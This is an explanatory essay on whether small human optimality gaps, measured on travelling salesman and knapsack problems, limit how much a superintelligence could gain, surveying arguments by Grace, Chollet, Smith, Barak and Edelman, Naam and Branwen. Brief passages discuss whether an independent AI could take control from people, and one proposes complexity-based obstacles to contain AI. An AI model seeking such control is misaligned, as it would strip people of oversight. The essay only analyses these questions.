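# Near-optimal human performance as a limit on what superintelligence can gain

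## Hard problems, best answers and how the distance between them is measured

An optimisation problem asks for the best answer among many allowed ones, such as the shortest delivery round or the cheapest staff rota. There are often far too many allowed answers for anyone to check them all, yet on some of these problems people working by eye come within a few percent of the best one. If people are already that close, a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, might have little left to gain on those problems. Whether that follows depends on what "hard", "best" and "close" mean. The travelling salesman problem is useful for defining these terms because computers can find the exact best answer on small maps.

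### The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest closed route that visits each city on a list once, given the distance between every pair of cities. Suppose four cities sit at the corners of a rectangle 3 km wide and 4 km long, so each diagonal is 5 km. There are only three different round trips. The shortest follows the edges and is 14 km long. The route along both diagonals and the two short sides is 16 km, and the route along both diagonals and the two long sides is 18 km.

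If the starting city is fixed on a map of n cities, the other n − 1 cities can follow in (n − 1)! orders (the product of all the whole numbers up to n − 1). Each loop appears twice among these, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours. Four cities give 3 tours and ten give 181,440. With 24 cities there are about 1.29 × 10²² tours, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly 410,000 years to check them all.

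A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. A pack of cards has 52! possible orders, yet a child can sort one in a few minutes. The TSP has shortcuts too, but the known ones help less. Bellman and, separately, Held and Karp published the classic one in 1962. It finds the shortest way through each small group of cities, ending at each possible last city, and builds the answers for larger groups from those for smaller ones. *Improved Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (2026) states that its running time for n cities grows like n² × 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, 24 cities need about 10 billion steps and take seconds, while 100 cities need about 10³⁴ steps and would take tens of millions of times the present age of the universe. Each added city roughly doubles the work, and *Quantum Space-Time Tradeoffs for TSP and Hypercube Path via Extremal Set Systems* (2026)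 notes that no one has yet achieved slower growth for the general problem on an ordinary computer. A quantum algorithm lowers the 2 to 1.728, so the growth is still exponential.

### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call the TSP NP-hard. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains this to mean that nobody currently knows a method that guarantees the best tour on every map in time that grows polynomially with the number of cities, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. Whether such a method exists is the question of P versus NP, which is still open. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) records that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about hardness than P ≠ NP.

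*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026) introduces problems of this kind with the common description that their answers are easy to check but hard to find. This fits the TSP only when it is posed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the four towns have a tour shorter than 15 km. Anyone who sees the 14 km tour can add up its four distances and answer yes. But that sum doesn't show that 14 km is the shortest possible length, which depends on all the other tours too.

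NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most of the instances people care about are manageable. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the view that hard problems will keep AI weak, gives the example of logistics companies, which optimise their routes heavily every day. But Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed maps on which the solving time of Concorde, a standard program for exact solutions, grows exponentially with the number of cities. Records for solving particular large maps therefore don't change the worst case.

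### Finding a good tour and proving it best

A heuristic, or rule of thumb, is meant to find a good tour without guaranteeing the best one. The simplest is to always go to the nearest unvisited city. This is quick but ignores later steps, so it tends to skip cities that then require a long trip at the end. Another heuristic starts with the outer ring of cities, the ones a rubber band stretched around the map would touch, then adds the inner cities one at a time, each where it adds the least length.

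Some heuristics come with an approximation ratio, a guaranteed bound on how far the answer can be from the best, whatever the instance. Azarmehr and Behnezhad (2026), in *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time*, recall a well-known example with a ratio of 2:

- Take the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. Deleting one road from the best tour also leaves a network that connects them all, so the shortest network cannot be longer than the best tour.
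- Travel every road of this network twice, out and back. The trip is at most twice as long as the best tour.
- Whenever the trip would return to a city it has already visited, go straight to the next new one. As long as a direct road is never longer than a detour, this adds nothing.

In the rectangle, the shortest network measures 10 km (two short sides and one long side), so the resulting tour can be no longer than 20 km. The actual tour is 14 km, which is the shortest possible. The ratio has to hold for the worst map, so results on other maps can be much better.

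Proving that a tour is the shortest requires a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, an account of the shortest tour through 81,998 South Korean bars, explains how to find one. The method gives every link between two stops a value between 0 and 1, and the values at each stop must add up to two because a tour uses two links at every stop. All tours satisfy this rule, but so do some arrangements that are not tours, such as two separate loops or a set of half-used links. The shortest arrangement that satisfies the rule therefore cannot be longer than the shortest tour, so its length is a lower bound.

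The bound is usually too low at first. The program raises it by adding rules that every tour obeys but the current arrangement breaks. One such rule requires the links leading out of any group of stops to add up to at least two, which excludes separate loops. When new rules stop helping, the program picks a link, splits the tours into those that use it and those that do not, and works on each set separately. The proof is complete once the program has shown that no set can contain a tour shorter than the best one found.

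For the Korean bars, proving that the tour was the shortest possible took much longer than finding it. Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading heuristic program, LKH, received the data on 10 December 2024 and within an hour had a tour 0.09% longer than the shortest possible. Helsgaun found the shortest tour the next day, although nobody could yet be sure of it. The proof took about three months and, by a rough estimate, 44 years of processor time.

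A similar, older case is a TSP with 85,900 points that came from a chip-design task at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. By 1991, according to the University of Waterloo's history of the record, a heuristic had found a tour within 0.1% of the optimum. The exact solution came only in 2005–06. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) reports that it took more than 136 years of processor time, and that the optimal length matched that of a tour LKH had already found. Re-checking the finished proof took 569 hours of computer time.

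Much of the literature still gives 85,900 points as the largest TSP solved exactly, but the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* has since listed optimal tours through 109,399 and 119,614 stars. For much larger instances, computers have so far produced only very good tours and lower bounds slightly below their lengths. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 populated places and research bases worldwide. Yuichi Nagata found the current best tour in October 2025. It is 7,515,755,912 metres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record. The best lower bound, from 2007, is 7,512,218,268 metres, so the tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible one, or about 3,500 km in 7.5 million. The gap may be smaller, because the shortest possible tour may be longer than the bound. For an instance with 1.33 billion stars, the best tour is within 0.38% of optimal.

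### The optimality gap

The usual measure of how close an answer comes to the best is the optimality gap. For a tour that a person has drawn, it is

(length of the human tour − length of the best tour) / length of the best tour.

Somebody who chose the 16 km tour of the four towns would have a gap of 2/14, or 14.3%. When the best length is unknown, researchers can use the lower bound instead, as the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* does for its unsolved maps. This can overstate the gap but never understate it. Yan and colleagues' maps had between 10 and 24 cities, and Concorde computed the best tour for every one. The average human gap, from about 6% to 11% depending on the number of cities, was therefore measured from the best tours rather than from lower bounds.

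The gap measures a tour's excess length as a fraction of the best tour's length, whereas the possible saving is a fraction of the current tour's length. If the best tour is 100 km long, a tour with an 11% gap is 111 km long, and replacing it with the best one saves 11 km out of 111, or 9.9%. In general, a gap of g allows a saving of at most g/(1 + g). The two figures are almost equal for small gaps, but a tour twice as long as the best has a gap of 100% and allows a saving of 50%. This limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any solver, provided that the cities and distances stay the same.

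The gap measures solution quality, meaning how good an answer is by the problem's own measure, which here is length. The formula does not include the time taken, the resources used to find the tour, or the number of maps a solver can handle in a day. Participants in the experiment by Yan and colleagues had two seconds per city, or 48 seconds for a map of 24 cities, but a program that returned the same tour in a thousandth of a second would have the same gap. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also keeps these matters separate, because two solvers can face the same steep growth in difficulty and still differ in speed by several orders of magnitude if one has better hardware or code, and a solver with more resources can also run many copies of itself. A dispatcher who plans twenty rounds a day and a program that plans two million are equal in solution quality if both have a gap of 5%.

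The headroom on a task is the distance between present human performance and the best performance possible. A superintelligence would by definition outdo the best people at nearly every cognitive task, but the definition does not specify by how much. According to the ceiling argument, its advantage in solution quality must be small on tasks where human optimality gaps are small. If people's answers are already within a few percent of the best possible, no solver can improve on them by more than that, however intelligent it is.

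## The argument that little room is left above human performance

The ceiling argument covers one task at a time. A conclusion about superintelligence in general takes two more premises, one about which tasks matter and one about what a small gain is worth:

1. On a certain task, people's answers are close to the best possible.
2. No agent, however intelligent, can beat the best possible answer.
3. So no agent can do much better than people on that task.
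4. The tasks that matter are like this one.
5. A small gain on a task has only small consequences.

If all five hold, a superintelligence could not change much by giving better answers than people do.

### Which steps are arithmetic

Premise 2 is true by the definition of "best", and premise 3 follows from the first two. Gains in things people want more of are limited too, like the savings from a better route. If people already get a fraction f of the greatest possible value, a perfect solver would get 1/f times as much. At 95%, that is a gain of 5.3%. A solver can get twice as much value as people only where people get half the greatest possible value or less.

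The arithmetic holds only for a fixed measure and a fixed problem. A robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around a warehouse, but as Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the owner can put barcode tags on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself. The best possible performance on the old floor no longer limits performance on the new one. Premise 1 also depends on measuring human performance against the best possible answer. Concorde can find that answer for a map of 24 cities, but nobody knows it for most things people do.

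The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5. Suppose that 90% of the value people produce comes from tasks with only 5% left to gain, and the other 10% from tasks that could yield ten times as much. For every 100 units of value produced now, perfect performance would raise the 90 to 94.5 and the 10 to 100, nearly doubling the total. So even if most tasks are near their limit, the argument holds only if the rest are unimportant or have fairly little room for improvement.

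Premise 5 connects two different measures, and there is no fixed way to convert one into the other. If a driver has an eight-hour shift and a round that takes eight hours and twenty minutes, a 4% saving in time means the company doesn't need a second driver. On another day, the same 4% saves only twenty minutes of wages.

### Kinds of task with little headroom

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, lists gaps in the case that AI could cause human extinction. One gap is that nobody has shown how much room there is to improve on human performance. Grace describes three kinds of task that seem to have little.

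On some tasks, people know what the best possible performance is and can get close to it. A machine cannot win at tic-tac-toe more often than the best human players, or solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably.

On some tasks, people already achieve most of the possible value. A fork, for example, is probably useful mostly because it has a handle with prongs on the end. A machine might come up with improvements more than twice as fast as human designers, but it could not make each fork twice as valuable, because forks are "already 95% as good as they can be". The 95% is only an illustration, but the conclusion follows from it, since the most anyone could add is 5.3% of a fork's current value.

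In Grace's remaining kind of task, further improvement quickly becomes intractable. The examples are problems in hard complexity classes and chaotic systems such as the weather, which AI probably can't predict much further ahead than people can. Unlike a fork, which has little headroom because it is simple, these tasks have little because they are complicated. A hard routing problem may well have a better answer that would take too much computation to find, so these tasks involve a different argument, about the difficulty of searching.

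Grace guesses that there is "a lot" of headroom overall, but doesn't think this is obvious. People seem to do some things by very inefficient methods. For instance, they can keep only a few digits in their heads, so they could perhaps have foreseen before calculators existed that machines would do arithmetic much faster. Grace also reports thinking about macroeconomics with what feel like intuitions about water. In other tasks, such as chess, the best possible performance may be far above anything yet seen. In others, doing the same work twice as fast is twice as good. Grace also points to contests, where what counts is beating the opponent. Grace therefore accepts the argument for forks but doubts that the important tasks are like forks.

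Grace also describes what the world might look like if that doubt were wrong. Much better commercial decisions would add some value everywhere, but most products would already have been close to their potential. Science would have a brief golden age and then be very fast only in fields where thinking had been the main bottleneck, which would not include medicine.

### Intelligence with an upper bound

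Grace sorts tasks one by one, whereas François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, places the limit in intelligence itself. In posts from March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes at length on the blog Noahpinion (2026), Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He says people wrongly picture it as an unbounded quantity like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. A furnace's efficiency is a ratio of this sort. If 95% of the fuel's heat already reaches the house, no engineer can raise that share by more than about a twentieth. Chollet himself compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", where any further improvement is marginal once the ball is round enough.

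Chollet thinks even smart people fall somewhat short of the bound, and that machines will also process information faster, hold more in working memory and recall it perfectly. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools, so the comparison is between a machine and a person with a computer. That makes a large difference on the travelling salesman problem, because a dispatcher who runs LKH will often get a route only a small fraction of a percent longer than the shortest possible one, which is much closer than people get by eye.

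Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not like height but calls the post as a whole "mostly wrong". Intelligence could have an upper limit, as Chollet claims, without people being close to it. A furnace's efficiency has an upper limit of 100% whether it runs at 95% or at 30%. Chollet gives no figure for how close people are to the limit. If intelligence is many abilities rather than one, people could also be near the limit in some of them and far from it in others.

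About a year before Chollet's posts, Smith suggested that people may be extremely specialised in finding patterns in sparse data, combining them into intuition and judgement, and putting them into words. In those narrow areas, they may already be close to the theoretical maximum. This would explain why AI had improved so much at mathematics and coding over the previous year while ordinary conversation with a chatbot didn't seem much more intelligent. Smith's example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman on mathematics but like a fairly smart normal person on where to have lunch, a choice at which AI may never be much better than thoughtful people.

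The suggestion has to leave out mathematics because Smith's post opens with an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle in 87 years. For lunch and films, the evidence is only an impression. There is no known best restaurant to measure recommendations against. A person who can't tell a very good recommendation from a slightly better one will also find all good advisers about equal, whether or not people are near the maximum possible performance.

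Smith's reason for expecting a maximum is stronger than the example. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even a perfect mind with unlimited computing power can extract only what the data contain, and people can measure only part of the world. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think human forecasts of events such as elections are already near the irreducible error, the error that no forecaster with the same information could remove. Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who describes human knowledge as sparse facts, with reasoning filling the gaps between them. A smarter reasoner fills the gaps better and faster but produces no new facts. Smith treats all this as a possibility and argues that AI could bring large productivity gains even if it is true.

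### Long-term planning

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that better information processing brings diminishing returns as the planning horizon gets longer, so "an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO". They still expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery.

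Barak and Edelman base their argument on how forecasts get worse as they look further ahead. Close to the present, a sophisticated model is much more accurate than a simple one. As the horizon lengthens, the errors of both grow, until even the best model does no better than a simple rule such as predicting the average for the season, and extra ability no longer helps. Barak and Edelman cite weather forecasting, where this is well documented, and say that economic forecasting seems to follow the same pattern. They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to concentrate on questions that are neither so easy that a rule of thumb nearly settles them nor so hard that even sophisticated statistical models do no better than chance.

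In a chaotic system, more precise measurement brings steeply diminishing returns. Suppose an error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. Halving the initial error then extends the useful forecast by two days, and making it a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by about twenty, because 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰. In this example, longer forecasts are possible in principle, but each equal extension multiplies the precision required by the same factor.

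Barak and Edelman extend the argument from weather to leadership using the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. On average, doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet the chief executives earned about 1.9 million kronor a year, three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

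I think this comparison is weak evidence. Doctors do not come from the top 0.1% either, so the same reasoning would imply that information processing is not the key to medicine, which Barak and Edelman count among the more cognitively demanding jobs. Boards and voters also choose leaders for many reasons other than how well they will plan. And we can't tell from scores within the human range what an ability far outside it would be worth.

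Two readers raised other objections in the essay's comments. One pointed out that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy with a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. The other objected to the division of jobs because scientists make long-term plans too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

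Barak and Edelman also compare AI with humans who use AI, rather than with humans alone. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI, and expect the second to have little or no advantage. Grace similarly argues that an AI that makes art would be far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with AI tools. If they are right, an independent AI has less of an advantage over people and would find it harder to take control from them. In both examples, though, AI has already changed the work a great deal, and the small gap is between two ways of using it.

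### The argument from search costs

People often confuse the ceiling argument with another that also starts from hard problems and concludes that a superintelligence would be weak. In that argument, many better answers may exist, but finding them takes too many resources.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made this argument in two posts disputing the idea that AI could quickly make itself enormously more intelligent. Naam's example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but the field is still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Naam expects the difficulty of designing minds to grow in a similar way. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort N², Naam writes, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent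 as itself.

The 70% seems to come from taking a square root. Twice the effort gives N² = 2, so N is about 1.41, which is 70% of 2. But a team at level 1 had just built an AI at level 2, which this calculation would rule out. Naam's second post sets the scale so that a mind at level 1 can build one at level 2. If the effort a mind can put in is proportional to its level, a mind at level x can build one at level 2√x, and successive minds have levels 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4. Growth does level off, as Naam says it will for almost any non-linear difficulty, but at four times the ability of the original team, which is a large gain.

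Branwen similarly objects that the importance of an improvement depends on where it stops relative to human ability, and that it need not continue forever. Branwen adds that an AI could "design" a mind 100% as intelligent as itself by making a copy, and that Naam's model holds computing power fixed, although the AI could acquire more.

Adams gave a more general version in April 2026. Adams argues that "intelligence" has no technical definition from which anyone could prove a limit, but that hardness does. Complexity theory classifies a problem by considering every possible way of solving it on any machine that works on the principles of known computers, so its results hold "no matter how clever" the solver is. Cryptographers already rely on this when they design codes that can be broken only by solving a hard problem. Adams suggests building obstacles around AI in the same way, and expects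 AI to run into plenty of natural ones anyway.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), a LessWrong forum post, raises an older form of the worry by comparing intelligence to a searchlight. Progress would speed up only if each increase in brightness extended the beam by more than the increase in distance to the next discovery, and the post gives no reason to expect that. A commenter added that designing circuits and managing memory involve variants of the travelling salesman problem and other NP-hard problems, so improvements to hardware and software might soon bring diminishing returns. Another replied that hardware and software had already improved quickly. The post also asked why no learning program had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone, which a later comment notes one has since done.

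The argument that little room is left above human performance is separate from the argument that improvement takes too much computation, and either can apply without the other. On a small TSP map, people already come close to the best tour and a computer finds it easily, so there is little to gain but the search takes little computation. Someone without the key to a well-made code can read none of the message, so nearly all the possible improvement remains, but achieving it may take more computation than anyone has available. Both arguments apply to the World TSP, where almost nothing is left to gain and nobody has closed the remaining gap. Faster computers are a good answer to the argument about computation but not to the argument about room for improvement, because they don't make the best tour any shorter.

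### Eight steps, and the ones both arguments need

Branwen fills in the cost argument as eight steps, roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve, such as planning routes, proving theorems or playing Go, belong to hard complexity classes.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
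4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
6. So even an AI that becomes the best agent has only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all of them together do too.
8. So intelligent AIs will have only small long-term consequences in total.

Steps 4 and 5 serve the same purpose as the ceiling argument's premise that small gains on a task have small consequences. Both arguments also need step 7 to reach a conclusion about AI as a whole, although it is not stated among the five premises. Step 1 corresponds to the premise about which tasks matter, but it requires the important tasks to be hard to solve, while the ceiling argument requires that people already do them nearly as well as possible. Only the cost argument uses steps 2 and 3; the ceiling argument uses measured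 gaps instead.

Branwen calls the argument valid but says that each of the first five steps is questionable or false. Branwen's objection to the first is that people seldom need an exact answer to the worst case. A program can make random choices and accept a small chance of error, which repeated runs reduce below the chance of a hardware fault. It can exploit regularities in the data, as some sorting programs do when a list is already partly sorted. Or it can settle for an approximate answer, which is often very close to the best.

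That last reply weakens the argument that computational hardness limits AI, but it supports the argument that little room is left above human performance. If near-optimal answers take little computation to find, hardness does not keep an AI from finding them. But people with ordinary software can then find them too, which leaves an AI only the last fraction of a percent to gain. So if the small gaps on large TSP tours show that hard problems are no obstacle to AI, they are also evidence that AI can improve little on human performance at that task.

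Step 3, that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems, is true only of methods whose work grows steeply with problem size. With the classic exact method for the TSP, each added city roughly doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities. But if the work grows like n², the same machine can handle a problem about 32 times as large.

Computational hardness also limits both humans and machines. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as well as computers, and that machines would only need better imperfect heuristics than humans have to defeat people. Machines already beat people at chess and Go. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that computationally hard mathematics would keep people in work, and in the same passage named chess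 and Go as AI's most impressive successes. Branwen points out that those games are computationally hard in the same sense.

### Whether human methods are near the best possible

In 2011 some LessWrong users argued about premise 1 as it applies to the human mind, in the comments on XiXiDu (2011), *What To Do*. The post was about the mathematical physicist John Baez, who had explained that April why he was working on environmental problems and not on AI.

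One commenter doubted that an AI could improve itself very quickly by rewriting its software, because many basic procedures leave little room for improvement. One example was the determinant, a standard calculation on a square table of numbers. For a table with n rows, the simple method takes about n³ steps and the best known one about n^2.4. No method can take fewer than n², because it has to read every entry. This ceiling argument concerns speed rather than solution quality, and the exponents make the remaining room look smaller than it is. With 1,000 rows, going from n^2.4 to n² would cut the work by a factor of about 16, ignoring constant factors.

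Another commenter agreed that some problems leave little room for improvement on human performance, but saw no reason to expect this of most problems, weighted by their practical impact. The commenter thought it especially unlikely for skills at which people still greatly outperformed computers, and doubted that there was much reason to think the algorithms behind those skills were nearly optimal.

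The sceptic argued that people might be near the optimum at recognising faces and understanding other minds, because evolution has had a million years to make them good at both and children practise from a very young age. But the sceptic also saw a lot of evidence against this, such as Dunbar's number, a proposed limit on how many relationships one person can keep up, and the illusion of transparency, people's tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what they are thinking. The sceptic then argued instead that an AI that recognised faces faster and more reliably would be neat, but that this would not help it improve itself. That gives up the claim that people are near the optimum and relies on a claim about which tasks matter.

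The other commenter had a further reason to expect room above human performance. Humans were the first species on Earth with enough cognitive ability to build a civilisation, and there is no particular reason why that level of ability should be the highest possible. Neither commenter had a measurement of how far people fall short of the best possible performance in any of the skills they were arguing about.

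## How close people come to the best answer

For the travelling salesman problem, psychologists have the kind of measurement those commenters lacked. The largest collection is tsp150k, which Yan and colleagues published in July 2026. It contains 20,786,680 tours that 1,107 people drew on 150,000 maps, 30,000 at each of five sizes.

### Twenty million tours

People did the task as a game in the Chinese messaging app WeChat over sixteen weeks in 2023. Players saw a map of dots, with a star marking the starting city, and tapped the cities one by one to complete a tour. The instructions asked for short tours, but players never learned how long theirs were. Anyone who exceeded the limit of two seconds per city on one map got no credit for the whole block of 40 maps.

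| Cities | Average human tour, above the best possible | Shortest human tour, above the best possible | Average time taken | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 3.5 s | 20 s |
| 12 | 7.2% | 0.0% | 4.3 s | 24 s |
| 15 | 8.4% | 0.0% | 5.3 s | 30 s |
| 19 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 6.7 s | 38 s |
| 24 | 11.0% | 0.3% | 8.7 s | 48 s |

Players drew about 139 tours on each map. On a 24-city map, a perfect solver could shorten the average human tour by 9.9%, but the shortest human tour by only about 0.3%. Both figures support the premise that people come close to the best possible answer, but the average tour leaves about 33 times as much room for improvement as the shortest.

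People's tours were closer to the best tours in length than in route. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two tours use exactly the same links between cities, the human tours scored 0.58 when compared with the best ones. With 24 cities, almost nobody found the best tour, but a map like this has many good tours, and people usually find one of those.

The best of 139 attempts can be very good even if success is rare. If each attempt independently has a one-in-fifty chance of finding the best tour, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 139 will find it.

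The average gap of 11% partly reflects haste. At every size, players used only about 18% of the time they had, or roughly a third of a second per city, including the tap. The rewards encouraged speed, because each completed block earned one credit, whatever the length of its tours. Players with enough credits at the end of the week received 25 yuan, and two of the top 200 also won 500 yuan in a lottery. The task was also repetitive. The average player contributed nearly 19,000 tours, or about 39 hours of play at five minutes a block. People who took their time might do considerably better.

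### The average person, the best person and the crowd

The shortest of 139 tours doesn't show how well one very good solver would do, because a different player may have drawn the shortest tour on each map. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Combinatorial Problems* (Yi, Steyvers and colleagues, 2012) analyses older data from 101 people who each solved the same three maps, with 30, 60 and 90 cities. The average person's tours were 9.3% longer than the shortest possible, and the best person's were 2.4% longer. The shortest tour anyone drew on each map was on average about 0.75% longer than the shortest possible, but no single person drew all three.

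Yi and colleagues also combined everybody's tours into one. Their program didn't know where the cities were. It counted how many people had linked each pair of cities and gave popular links low scores and unpopular ones high scores. It then used LKH, the heuristic program that found the Korean bar tour, to look for the tour with the lowest total score. The combined tours were on average 0.2% longer than the best possible. On the 90-city map, the combined tour was the best possible, while the best individual's tour was 1.4% longer.

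The 0.2% figure is somewhat optimistic, because the formula that weighted popularity had two adjustable settings and the reported result uses the values that worked best on these same three maps. The worst values gave an average gap of 5.6%. Still, with settings close to the best ones, combining the tours of only 12 people could be expected to match or beat the best of all 101.

On these maps, a perfect solver could save 8.5% of the average person's distance, 2.3% of the best person's and 0.2% of the crowd's. The right figure for the ceiling argument depends on how people do the work now. If each driver plans their own route, the average matters most, and a perfect solver would help nearly everybody. If many people attempt the same problem and everyone then uses the best answer, as often happens in mathematics, the room for improvement is closer to the crowd's 0.2%.

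Using a crowd takes more labour, though. In the WeChat game, 139 attempts at a 24-city map took about 20 minutes of people's time in total, compared with less than nine seconds for one attempt. Somebody also has to recognise the best answer. This is easy for tours, because a program can add up their lengths, but it may be hard for business plans.

### More time, feedback and repeated attempts

Psychologists were studying how people solve these maps long before tsp150k. *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem* (Best, 2005) describes one of the earliest experiments, from 1968, in which Michie, Oldfield and Fleming found that people came close to matching a specialised search program and that one person beat it. MacGregor and Chu reviewed the research in *Human Performance on the Traveling Salesman and Related Problems* (2011).

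Best also reports much smaller gaps than those in the WeChat game. On maps of randomly placed points, people's tours were on average 1.7% too long with 10 points, 4.1% with 20 and 5.0% with 30. They spent about 15 seconds on 10 points and 29 seconds on 20, more than four times as long as the WeChat players spent on maps of about the same size. The extra time probably helped, but the people, the maps and the equipment also differed. The maps alone can make a large difference. Best's experiments found gaps of 2.7% with 10 points and 8.2% with 20, twice the figure for 20 random points, on a set of problems designed in 1996 to test whether points in the interior of a map make it harder.

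People's tours don't seem to get drastically worse as maps get larger, at least up to about a hundred points. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) tested problems with 10 to 120 points and found that solution time rose in proportion, or nearly in proportion, to the number of points. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, the abstract of a talk from October 2025, reports that people's tours are within 10% of the shortest length for up to 120 points. It suggests that people first see the points as clusters, then solve each cluster separately and join the results. When people grouped the same points in a separate task, their tours followed their own groupings perfectly in 52% of trials.

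In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) had 28 people draw tours on 28 maps, with as many attempts as they wanted, and told them the length of each tour. First attempts were on average 3.9% longer than the best possible tour and last attempts 1.2% longer, after an average of about eight attempts per map. When people revised a tour, they tended to keep links that belonged to the best one and replace links that did not, although they became worse at this after many attempts. The two averages aren't perfectly comparable, because people did not retry every map. The analysis also left out the 6.7% of tours that crossed themselves, which on a flat map are always longer than necessary. But the excess length fell by more than two-thirds, which suggests that a single quick attempt understates what people can do.

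People did less well in an informal test by a software developer. De Smet (2015), in *How good are human planners?*, asked 31 people at two training courses for software engineers to find the shortest tour of one map. They had almost 30 minutes, and a program calculated the length of each tour they tried. Their best attempts were still on average 9% longer than the shortest possible tour, which nobody found. The best person came within 0.3%, though De Smet recalls that this took longer than 30 minutes. The second best came within 2%.

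This test used only one map, which may have been unusually difficult. De Smet also led a project that makes planning software and set the exercise to show trainees how hard planning is, so the choice of map was not neutral. Still, the result is some evidence that haste does not explain the whole average gap. Participants had plenty of time and could see the length of every attempt, yet their average gap was only slightly smaller than the 9.8% that WeChat players averaged on 19 cities in about seven seconds. As in the larger experiments, the best person did far better than average.

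### When the map stops helping

All these experiments used small, flat maps that people could see in full. People are good at seeing clusters and outlines, so the maps may suit them unusually well. Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019), in *Investigating the role of the visual system*, tested this by changing how trips were scored without moving the cities. Students at Purdue University solved 30 maps with 50 cities each. In one group all the cities were red, and the students' tours were on average 12.6% longer than the best possible. In another group half the cities were blue, and a trip between cities of different colours counted as twice its distance on the screen. The students knew this rule, but their tours were 20.7% longer than the best possible under it. A third group saw the same two colours without the doubling, and their tours were 12.7% longer than the best possible, so the colours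 alone did not make the tours worse.

All three groups had the same number of cities and possible tours. The gap between people's tours and the best one grew by about two-thirds when distance on the screen no longer reliably indicated cost. The same mismatch occurs in many real routing problems, where a motorway, a toll or a one-way street can make a nearby address slow or expensive to reach. People's results on plain maps therefore probably overstate how well they would solve such problems by eye.

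A problem's difficulty for computers is a poor guide to how well people will do on it. The 101 people whose tours Yi and colleagues analysed also tried to draw the shortest network connecting all the points, without making a round trip. A simple program solves this problem exactly and quickly by repeatedly adding the shortest link to a new point, yet people's networks were still 6.1% too long on average. Their tours were only 9.3% too long, even though finding the shortest tour is NP-hard.

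### Packing a knapsack

The knapsack problem is numerical rather than spatial. A person has a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and must choose the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit. Like the TSP, it is NP-hard. Taking the items with the most value per unit of weight first is a sensible start, but it can leave space that another combination would use better.

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight such problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. More valuable selections earned more money. On average, people achieved 97.4% of the greatest possible value, so a perfect solver would have got about 2.7% more. Adding items at random until nothing else fitted would have achieved 85.3%. People found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts overall, but in only about 3% of attempts on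 the hardest problem.

People generally came closest to the best value on the problems where they found the best selection least often. Eight problems are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a small average gap from the best value doesn't mean people have nearly solved the problem.

People who found the best selection often may not have realised it. About 31% of those who found it on their first attempt failed to find it again on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that most successful solvers didn't know they had succeeded, but this result supports that only for the 31%, since the rest found the selection again and may have recognised it.

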